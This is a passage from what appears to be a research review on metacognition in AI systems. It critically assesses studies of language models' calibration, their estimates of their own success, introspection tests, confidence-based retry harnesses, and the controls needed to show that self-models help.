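| MetaCtrl | A separate controller without a budget | 59.0% | 47.3% |

A reminder alone had almost no effect, whereas training the reasoner to judge difficulty cut the text by about a third without hurting accuracy. But such training doesn't always work. AdaCtrl also teaches the reasoner to assess difficulty and set a budget, yet on MATH-500 it was less accurate than the uncontrolled reasoner (74.0% versus 85.2%) and wrote 11.9% more text. Wen and colleagues took most of the figures for rival methods from earlier papers, whose settings they matched, so small differences between methods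 mean little.

The table doesn't show that a separate controller regulates reasoning better than the reasoner itself. MetaCtrl has 4 billion extra parameters, its own training and access to the reasoning as it develops, while D-Prompt relies on a judgement of the problem. None of Wen and colleagues' controllers was a copy of the reasoner. A fairer test would train such a copy to choose among the same four options at the same points.

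Methods that use the reasoner's internal signals come closer to self-monitoring. One of them, ASAG, uses the model's confidence and how widely its attention is spread to decide whether to continue. On the 14-billion-parameter reasoner, it was as accurate as MetaCtrl (74.0% against 74.1%) but cut the text by 26.9%, half as much as MetaCtrl did. The internal signals were therefore useful, but a fixed rule for acting on them cut less text than a learned rule that used only the text. No one has yet added a learned controller that uses both to this comparison.

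Such signals may well exist. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of metacognition in language models, cite work showing that DeepSeek-R1 can't estimate how long its own reasoning is. But smaller models trained on its output have reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they are. Overall, Liu and colleagues judge that language models are poor at allocating limited effort across several problems, estimating what more effort would bring, and deciding when to persist or move on.

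### Structured self-regulation and its overhead

Prompts can also require a model to plan its answer, monitor its work as it goes, and evaluate the result, in a fixed sequence. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) based such a prompt on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people manage their own learning. They tested it on two models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama-3, which normally answers without a long chain of reasoning, and Qwen3, which normally reasons first.

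They also built a router, in which the same model first decides whether a query needs a direct answer or the three phases. The router is limited to 60 tokens, so it adds little computation. The table gives Llama-3's accuracy.

| Task | Direct answer | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Three phases | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 80.71% | 77.98% | 69.55% | 69.55% |
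| MBPP: writing short programs | 64.64% | 69.79% | 66.51% | 66.51% |
| CRUXEval-O: predicting a program's output | 5.25% | 25.62% | 5.12% | 11.25% |
| CorrectBench: finding and fixing errors | 52.91% | 75.02% | 68.14% | 57.34% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common falsehoods | 49.57% | 49.82% | 51.16% | 49.75% |

On school maths, the three phases lowered Llama-3's score by about 11 percentage points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the model lost track of the problem while working through the instructions. The phases helped greatly with finding errors, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped more, and it also did better than the phases on every other task except TruthfulQA.

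Qwen3 did better with the three phases, scoring 91.65% on school maths, almost the same as with a direct answer (91.72%), and tying for the best result on CorrectBench. On writing programs, however, it scored 79.39% with the three phases and 85.25% with step-by-step reasoning. The three phases also gave its highest score on a large set of AIME problems, but that was only 5.89%. Elenjical and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, whereas in Wen and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 model of the same size solved 63.3% of the 2024 AIME problems using about 12,100 tokens on each. The limit therefore probably cut off most attempts, so the AIME comparison between prompts is uninformative.

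Elenjical and colleagues mainly claim that the method triples successful self-correction. Among the Qwen3 answers that human raters examined, the model corrected 12 of its 24 initial errors with the three-phase prompt, compared with 7 of 43 with the other prompts combined. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but the prompts led to different errors, and some may have been easier to fix. One of the other prompts, step-by-step reasoning, fixed 3 of 12, and the advantage over that prompt alone could easily be due to chance. The raters also preferred the three-phase answers for self-awareness in about 84% of comparisons. But the three-phase prompt tells the model to write out its monitoring and evaluation, so the raters may have been rewarding the presence of that text.

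The router did worst on the tasks where the choice between direct answers and the three phases mattered most. On school maths it scored the same as the three phases, which suggests that it sent nearly every problem through them, although direct answers were far more accurate. On CorrectBench it must have sent many queries to direct answering, because it lost about 11 of the 15 points that the three phases had gained over direct answers. Elenjical and colleagues think it classified queries by superficial features and treated short but demanding ones as easy.

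That explains the errors on CorrectBench but not those on school maths, where the router correctly classified the problems as needing several steps and still chose the worse method. It estimated how hard each query was, but the right choice depended on how much the three phases would improve this particular model's answers. The router had no predictive self-model. A simple record of how well Llama-3 had done with each method on each kind of task would have been a small one, like Russell's statistics on Othello, and would have led to the better choice in both cases.

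## Language models' estimates of their own success and what they are used for

The router in Elenjical and colleagues' experiments could estimate how hard a problem was, but not how well the model would do on it. A language model will usually estimate its own chance of success when asked. That estimate could help the model decide whether to attempt a task, when to give up and when to try again, but only if it is accurate in the way these decisions require.

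Suppose a model gives four tasks a 90% chance of success and six others an 80% chance, then succeeds at only the first four. Its discrimination, or sensitivity, is perfect (an AUROC of 1), because every success had a higher estimate than every failure. But its calibration is poor, because its estimates averaged 84% and it succeeded at 40% of the tasks. A second model that also succeeds at four tasks, but gives all ten a 40% chance, has perfect calibration and no discrimination (an AUROC of 0.5).

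Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into groups of similar values, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For the first model, this is

0.4 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.6 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.52

Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure costs one. The first model expects to profit from every task, so it attempts them all and loses $2. If someone who knew its record told it to attempt only tasks it rates above 85%, it would earn $4. No such advice can help the second model. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to repair than poor discrimination.

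### Before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they could solve than to those they failed. Estimates improved with capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the GPT and Llama models.

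Working on a task did not reliably improve models' estimates of their chances of success in a study by Barkan and colleagues. Ten models attempted 499 multi-step software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, giving a new estimate after every step and a final one after submitting their work. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The final estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

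The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) similarly found that reasoning before answering exam-style questions made models more confident, especially when the answer was wrong.

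*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder software problems. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the problem and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also read the proposed fix, but it could not run any tests. In one version, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

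| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. All three models were also slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, when they had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the problem is. But with only 100 problems, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

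Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes. A standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Such a correction does not change discrimination, so it would still be hard to tell which of GPT's fixes to trust. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad fixes than for good ones, which would help a reviewer tell them apart, but neither difference was statistically significant.

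Estimates made partway through a problem were no better as a guide to when to stop. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, when Claude was underconfident. The drop was 46 percentage points on problems that Claude solved and 38 points on problems that it failed. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped sharply would therefore have abandoned a slightly larger share of its successful attempts than of its failed ones.

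Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work. On average, GPT rated its own fixes at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated its own at 72% and GPT's at 91%. Kaddour and colleagues interpreted GPT's ratings as a preference for itself and Gemini's as the opposite. A simpler explanation is that both models rated GPT's fixes higher because they were better, since GPT solved more of the problems.

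### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model can usefully predict its own success without any information about itself, because some questions are hard for every model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that research on confidence often credits a model with metacognition when the model may only be judging the content of the question. Models can also judge question difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that a model's difficulty ratings for exam questions only weakly predicted which ones it got wrong.

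Researchers test for privileged access to separate self-knowledge from a sense of how hard a task is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines privileged access as a model's access to internal information that an observer can't reliably recover from the model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the usual test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind and number of examples. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

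In one task, a model is given the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and has to predict the second character of its own continuation without writing the continuation first. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompt, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage in self-prediction can't come from one model being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

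Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of another model's answers to change its behaviour, without training it further in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write and then extracts the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why self-prediction failed for longer outputs. Even after training, models predicted the length of their own responses no better than always guessing the most common answer would have. This is a problem for resource control, because allocating effort to an answer requires an estimate of how long it will take. If the explanation is right, self-prediction may also save little effort where it works, because the model must do most of the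 work of answering to predict its answer.

The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### The problem of similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected to Binder and colleagues' test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it could predict itself best by responding as a model like itself would, without any special access to its own state. A fair comparison needs a second model almost identical to the first.

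One study tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, it measured the difference between the probabilities each model assigned to them, and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-identical model.

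Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves once they allowed for how similar the models were to each other. A model's answers matched even its own probabilities only weakly, with no correlation above 0.25. Models also had no advantage when they chose between possible next words, even in nonsense text where neither word was right.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues tested models without training them to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But Binder and colleagues' second models came from other families or other versions of GPT, so similarity could explain some or all of the reported advantage. Training a near-identical model to predict the first one would settle this.

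*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, and attributes this to the model's access to the abstractions it has learned. It doesn't take these results as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. This may not matter much for resource control, since an accurate prediction is just as useful if it comes from resemblance rather than awareness.

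Another negative result concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judges which it was, while other models judge from the same text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. However, temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated the probability of each word, so the network can detect it only from how surprising the chosen words are. The test therefore provides little evidence about access to other internal states.

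Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps predict its behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models always came from different families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

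### Knowing whether an answer is right

Predicting whether an answer will be right is harder in one respect than predicting the answer itself, because correctness also depends on the truth, which a model can't look up inside itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own correctness. They trained Llama-3 70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time.

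This comparison is less informative than it looks because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly. A program that always predicted success would therefore have been right about 78% of the time. If neither model had learned to predict Llama's failures, the comparison couldn't show which had better information about Llama.

Other results from Xiao and colleagues are stronger evidence that knowledge of other models can replace self-knowledge. They trained a small model on the past successes and failures of eight models, and compared it with versions trained on the record of only one. In judging answers by Llama-3.1 8B, the version trained on all eight records had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the version trained only on Llama's record. The first version had eight times as many examples, but seven-eighths of them concerned other models. Much of what predicts one model's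 mistakes must therefore apply to other models too.

This overlap can also hide self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some from that model's hidden state and others from a different model's. Across five sets of questions, probes of the model itself generally had no clear advantage over the best alternative. But on factual questions, the models they compared were either both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe that detected only whether the second model knew the answer would therefore usually be right about the first model as well.

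Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes of the model itself now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, and this advantage appeared in all three models and all three question sets. They still had no advantage on maths problems. The advantage on factual questions grew in the later layers of the network, which fits the idea that the signal comes from retrieving a particular memory. Models differ in which facts they have stored, whereas a maths problem may be hard for similar reasons in every model.

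The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because these questions put the second model's probe at a disadvantage. If the second model knows the answer, the first model must have got it wrong, so any sign of the second model's knowledge pushes its probe towards the wrong prediction. Still, the result suggests that a model's hidden state contains some information about what that particular model knows. Like any probe result, it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

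### Accepting and declining work

Barkan and colleagues tested how models use such estimates by offering them nine programming contracts, one after another. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. Half of the tasks were beyond its ability, so on average a model that accepted everything would earn nothing, while one with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract offered. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see the results of its earlier contracts.

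Some models learned from this experience. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as at the start and made almost nothing. Sonnet did not get better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Declining contracts at random would not have raised its profits, so it must already have had some of this ability, which it could use once it became more selective.

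All the models stayed overconfident, including the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their decisions were consistent with their estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues found a cut-off such that the model usually accepted contracts with estimates above it and declined the rest. The cut-off could vary with how much the model had earned so far.

This is better evidence of control than a probe can give, but it has two weaknesses. First, a good fit doesn't always mean that the estimates mattered, because a model that accepted every contract would fit a low enough cut-off perfectly. Second, the models wrote each estimate just before the decision, in the same response, and may have chosen the decision to match it. A model that never had to state its chances of success might not take them into account.

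The cut-offs were high, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. An agent maximising average profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. If a model with no earnings requires 80%, it acts as if losing a dollar is four times as bad as gaining one is good (0.8 ÷ 0.2). But a high cut-off is also a sensible correction for overconfidence: 80% is the right cut-off if the model succeeds only half of the time when its estimate is 80%.

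*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) avoids some of these problems by inferring confidence from models' choices in games, such as whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. It also controls for signs of difficulty visible in the question itself. For most of the models whose internal probabilities were available, those probabilities still correlated with the choices, at nearly 0.5 in the best model. But the choices were often far from optimal, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer too many questions themselves. They apparently had some useful information about their confidence but used it too little.

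### A harness for confidence scores

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a system that takes a model's estimates of its own success and acts on them for the model. They first asked nine models to score their confidence from 0 to 1 before and after solving each of 100 problems. Higher scores generally went with more correct answers, but the length of the models' reasoning did not reliably follow their scores. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, while several open models reasoned for longer.

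That doesn't quite establish that the models fail to act on their estimates. It isn't always sensible to reason for longer when confidence is low, because further computation also has little value when a problem is hopeless. Barkan and colleagues' models did act on their estimates when they had an explicit choice. The difference may be that a model deciding on a contract has its estimate directly available and only two options.

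Cao and colleagues call their system a metacognitive harness and base it on Nelson and Narens's framework. It handles each question in five steps:

1. The model gives a "feeling of knowing" score for how likely it is to know the answer. It may not start solving the problem.
2. It solves the problem and gives a second score, a "judgment of learning", for how likely its answer is to be right, along with a short reason.
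3. A decision rule uses the two scores to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. The rule is a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups. Cao and colleagues fitted it to the 100 problems, for which they knew whether the model's answers were right.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning. The instructions tell it to try a different method. It makes at most four attempts.
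5. If there is more than one attempt, a fresh copy of the model reads them in random order, without the scores, and picks one.

One question was in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. The model's first score was 0.30 and its second was 0.18. The harness used all four attempts, and each produced a different province. The final step picked the second answer, Nam Dinh, which was correct. On an easy programming task, the model's first score was also 0.30, but its score after solving the task was 0.99, and the harness stopped.

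Cao and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, a gain far too large to be due to chance on so many questions. The table compares the harness with four other ways to use extra computation. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and revises it. Budget forcing makes it reason for longer. In the last two methods, the model attempts every question four times, and a separate scoring model in one method or a language model in the other chooses among the attempts.

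| Method | Attempts per question | Cost per question | Accuracy | Points gained per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.3% | – |
| Self-Refine | 1.5 | $0.45 | 52.4% | 25 |
| Budget forcing | 1.0 | $0.67 | 51.5% | 8 |
| Four attempts, scoring model | 4.0 | $1.32 | 49.8% | 1 |
| Four attempts, aggregator | 4.0 | $1.42 | 53.7% | 5 |
| Harness | 2.4 | $0.78 | 56.9% | 18 |

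The last column divides the gain in percentage points by the extra cost per question over a single attempt. The harness gained 8.6 points for an extra $0.49, or about 18 points per extra dollar. It beat the four-attempt aggregator by more than three percentage points at little more than half the cost. Self-Refine gained less but was better value, at about 25 points per extra dollar.

Self-Refine's figure depends on an odd reported cost. Self-Refine cost $0.41 per science question and a single attempt cost $0.50, even though Self-Refine includes a first attempt and then adds to it. Without the science questions, Self-Refine gained about 12 points per extra dollar and the harness about 14. The costs are therefore too uncertain to show which is better value.

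Value per dollar also isn't the only consideration. Overall, the harness costs $0.33 more per question than Self-Refine and gets 4.5 more questions right in every hundred. Each additional right answer therefore costs about $7, which someone who needs right answers badly enough would pay.

### Did the scores make the difference?

The harness gives the model more attempts, feedback on the earlier ones and a final selection, any of which could help even if the scores were meaningless. So Cao and colleagues tested other versions of the harness on a sample of 100 questions, including one that retried just as often but at random.

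| Version | Average attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | 44.0% |
| Full harness | 2.6 | 47.0% |
| Random retries | 2.6 | 45.7% |
| Only the score after solving | 2.8 | 45.0% |
| Only the score before solving | 3.1 | 42.0% |
| Simple formula in place of the fitted rule | 2.4 | 42.0% |
| No feedback from earlier attempts | 4.0 | 45.0% |
| Full reasoning from earlier attempts | 3.1 | 40.0% |

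The sample is much too small to support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement doesn't come simply from more attempts. The full harness beat random retries by 1.3 percentage points, or about one question, and the 95% confidence interval for the full harness's accuracy runs from 37% to 57%. In this sample, it answered only three more questions correctly than a single attempt did, so there was little improvement to explain. Running random retries on all 1,859 questions would be a much better test.

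When the harness used the scores to determine when to stop, the answers it accepted after one attempt were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. The scores can therefore reduce computation by identifying answers that need no second attempt, but it remains unclear how much they improve accuracy.

The benefit was also concentrated in questions where the model's confidence was low after the first attempt. Accuracy on these rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on high-confidence questions fell from 67% to 64%. This fits with the harness directing effort well, but the low-confidence questions also had more room for improvement, so retrying them could have helped whatever prompted the retry.

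It is less clear that the scores reflect self-knowledge. A model's confidence varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, so it indicated which problems were difficult much better than which answers were right. Cao and colleagues therefore hide the scores from the copy that makes the final selection. A model that only judged how hard each question looks would show the same variation in confidence. The 100 problems also mixed text, programming and images. If a model does better at some of these than at others, it can tell likely successes from likely failures fairly well just by recognising the type of problem. Replacing Sonnet's scores with another model's ratings of the same questions would show whether the harness needs Sonnet's assessment of its own abilities.

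Most of the control in the harness comes from outside the model. Cao and colleagues supplied the retry loop, the instructions for each step and a rule fitted to problems they had already graded. The rule matters because most models' raw scores were badly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash's score before solving, for example, had an AUROC of 0.82 but a calibration error of 0.47. Combining its two scores in a fitted rule cut the error to 0.15 and left discrimination about as good as before.

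Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models to pass all of Cao and colleagues' tests of discrimination and calibration. They ran the full harness only on Sonnet 4.6 because its scores were the most reliable, so the 8.6-point gain has been shown for only that model. Several others discriminated as well or better, so a fitted rule might have made their scores usable too.

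## Separating self-knowledge from extra capacity, information and computation

Like Cao and colleagues' harness, most systems with a self-model also have other advantages over the comparison agent. They may have more parameters, more information, an additional training signal, or more computation and memory. Each of these could produce a benefit by itself, so each needs its own control.

### Four rival explanations and their controls

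A self-model usually makes the network larger. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that every auxiliary task adds its own parameters. If a parameter-matched agent, for example one with wider layers, performs as well as the agent with the self-model, extra size is enough to produce the benefit. If it performs worse, size alone does not explain the benefit, but the other three explanations remain possible. A careful researcher would also try putting the extra parameters in more than one place, since a wider layer may not suit the task.

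A self-model may also contain information that the agent would otherwise lack. To control for this, researchers can give the comparison agent the same information in another form. In the game of catch, they could replace the display with the window's starting position and a list of its moves, from which the agent could work out where the window is. If the agent then played well, it had only been missing information. If it still played badly, the display must have helped by giving the position in a ready-to-use form.

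To test whether a benefit comes from the extra training signal an auxiliary loss provides, researchers can keep the loss and the module but replace the targets with random ones. If the agent does equally well, the benefit doesn't depend on it learning about itself. If the true targets work better, self-monitoring still might not be necessary. Xie points out that predicting rewards or the next action could bring similar benefits.

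The same information can have quite different effects as an input and as a training signal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2016 comparison between an agent that received a depth map, which gives the distance to each part of a scene, as an extra input and one that had to predict depth as an auxiliary task. The agent that predicted depth did significantly better. A control for information alone would not have accounted for this benefit.

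Finally, self-models use computation, and some add memory. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning, treats auxiliary training as one way to use a larger training budget. An equal-budget control lets the comparison agent use the same amount of computation for something else, such as more training, longer reasoning or more attempts. If the self-model provides memory, the comparison agent should have the same amount and be free to store anything in it. Agents with the same number of parameters can still use different amounts of computation, because one may run a module ten times where another runs it once.

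### Arbitrary targets can help

Random targets are an important control because they can improve learning even when they have nothing to do with the agent's own processing. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, explain how this can happen in reinforcement learning. They divide the agent's estimate of future reward into two parts:

V = Φw

The representation, Φ, turns each situation into a list of features, and the output weights, w, combine these features into an estimate. During training, the representation changes at the rate

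dΦ/dt = α(R + γPΦw − Φw)wᵀ

α is the learning rate, R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and P gives the probability that one situation follows another. The expression in brackets is the error in the estimate.

If the agent never finds a reward, an estimate of zero is always correct, and the agent can reach it by shrinking w to nearly zero. But w also multiplies the error, so the representation then almost stops changing, and the agent learns little about its surroundings.

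Extra outputs that all predict the same missing reward don't necessarily solve this. Lyle and Rowland analysed an idealised agent with a very large number of such outputs and fixed output weights, and found that its representation still shrank towards zero. They then considered random cumulants, which are invented rewards. Each extra output has to predict the future total of a different random reward, and the representation follows

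dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + Z

where I is the identity matrix and Z is a random term that comes from the invented rewards.

The effect is easiest to see with a single situation that always leads back to itself, and a single feature, φ. If γ is 0.9, φ changes at the rate −0.1φ + z, where z is the random term. Because of z, φ settles at 10z instead of decaying to zero, so the representation doesn't collapse.

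Lyle and Rowland tested this on five Atari video games and a version of Pong in which the agent never saw negative rewards. Random cumulants generally worked well where rewards were rare, particularly in Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, random cumulants also improved performance in games with frequent rewards, although learning was unstable in Seaquest.

An earlier paper, *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020), also used invented rewards and found that they could help when real ones were sparse. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) proposed adapting the method so it would not interfere with learning in games like Seaquest.

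These targets were arbitrary, but each invented reward, or cumulant, depended on the situation, so the agent had to learn which situations tend to follow which to predict the reward's future total. If a target instead changed at random every time the agent returned to the same situation, the agent could learn only the target's average. A self-model can therefore beat a control with pure noise more easily than one with random cumulants. Xie describes the targets in the 2026 predator experiments only as random, which could mean either kind.

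Even so, Xie's add-on modules did not clearly do better with true targets than with random ones. The re-routed agent scored higher than the agent with random targets after long training in the fixed world (d = 0.42), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Results from language models also suggest that the content of a target can matter less than having one. Lin's shuffled targets kept most of the early benefit of predicting the right result, and Wang's meaningless targets worked at least as well as true observations. But arbitrary targets don't always help, and in *ALOHA* they produced no significant improvement.

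### Counting weights in the game of catch

In Wilterson and Graziano's agent, the network's size and the information it receives can vary separately. The agent sees two arrays of 100 pixels each, and its memory covers ten time steps, so its network has 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 inputs. Each input connects to all 200 units in the first layer, which makes 400,000 weights. Half of these, 200,000, connect to the display of the attention window.

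When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the display, the network kept its nominal size but lost the display's information. If a pixel that is off counts as zero, the network also lost the use of the 200,000 weights attached to the display. Leaving out the output layer and the constant terms, this reduced its working weights from 480,000 to 280,000, of which 2 × 200 × 200 = 80,000 were in the second and third layers.

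A fairer control would be an agent that sees only the playing field but has 300 units in each layer. It would have

1,000 × 300 + 2 × 300 × 300 = 480,000

working weights, the same as the original agent with its display. If it learned the game, lost capacity could explain much of the original result. If it failed, the explanation would have to involve the information or the form in which the display provided it.

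Lost capacity seems unlikely to be the main reason Piefke and colleagues' network failed to learn the game without the square. The network has four layers of 1,000 units. If its inputs are two arrays of 100 pixels, it has about 3.2 million weights before the output layer, and only 100,000 of them, or 3%, are attached to the square. The network's lack of memory may also have contributed to the failure.

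### Random features and borrowed signals

Two stricter controls keep the self-model's connections and change only what passes through them.

One control replaces the self-signal with random numbers that have the same dimension and spread. In Xie's re-routed agent, the self-model's forecast added 32 inputs, and therefore 1,024 weights, to the first layer of the part of the network that chooses actions. These weights account for nearly all of the difference in size between the re-routed agent (about 38,400 parameters) and the add-on agent (about 37,400). Replacing the forecast with 32 random numbers, as Xie suggests, would keep those weights in use.

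If an agent with random features performed as well as one with a self-model, the content of the self-model's signal would be irrelevant. If it performed worse, the content might matter, but the random features might also have hurt performance, because the agent has to learn to ignore them. Researchers should therefore also test an agent with neither signal. If the agent with a self-model outperforms the one with random features but not the one with neither, the self-model has not been shown to help.

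For the other control, researchers could record the display from one game of catch and replay it during another. The square would still start at the top and move plausibly, but it would no longer show where the agent's window was. Unlike random numbers, the replay would have the regular patterns of a real self-signal. If it helped as much as the live display, those patterns would be enough to produce the benefit; otherwise, the benefit would depend on information about the current game.

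The agent would have to train with the borrowed signal from the start, because swapping the signals after training would show only how much it had come to rely on its own display.

Another test replaces an agent's own signal with one from a different agent in the same situation. Suppose a language model decides whether to retry a question by using another model's confidence instead of its own. If this works equally well, the useful information is probably about the question's difficulty. If the model's own confidence works better, even though each model's confidence is equally accurate about its own answers, that would be good evidence for self-knowledge. The second model should be as similar as possible to the first, for the reason Song and colleagues gave in their criticism of introspection tests.

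### How many runs a small effect needs

A control is informative only if the experiment is large enough to detect a difference. For two independent groups of equal size, the approximate number of runs needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect size. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so that it detects a real effect of this size four times in five.

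Xie's re-routed agent beat the agent without self-monitoring by d = 0.15. Detecting an effect that small takes

2 × 2.8² / 0.15² ≈ 700

seeds per group, and Xie used 20. With 20, the power is only about 8%, so the experiment would almost certainly have found no significant difference even if self-monitoring had a real effect of this size.

It also couldn't rule out much larger effects. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.47 to 0.77. The agent without self-monitoring scored 1.03 food items per death, and self-monitoring might have lowered that score by 0.16 or raised it by 0.26. With 20 seeds per group, a test has 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 or more.

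Using the same seeds for both designs can reduce the number of runs needed, but only if a seed that produces a good score with one design tends to do so with the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, about 350 pairs would be enough. Xie's figures for the re-routed and add-on agents imply a correlation close to zero, so pairing would probably save few runs here.

The figure of 700 also assumes that the true effect is 0.15, which is only an estimate. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a benefit would justify self-monitoring. For example, if a designer would adopt it only for an effect of at least 0.5, 63 seeds per group would be enough.

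The number of questions also matters for language models. In Cao and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, the full harness beat random retries by 1.3 percentage points. If exactly one of the two versions was right on 15% of questions, detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 7,000 questions. The full set of 1,859 would be enough to detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more.

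### Which studies used which controls

In the table, "present" means a comparison or the design largely rules out the rival explanation. "Partial" means the control was indirect, covered only some of the experiments or left an important difference. A dash means the control doesn't apply, for example because there was no auxiliary loss. "Random signal" means random features or decisions in place of the self-signal.

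| Study | Equal size | Same information | Random targets | Equal budget or memory | Random signal | Borrowed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | Partial | Partial | – | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Piefke and colleagues | Partial | Partial | – | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Liu and colleagues | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Saxena and colleagues | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
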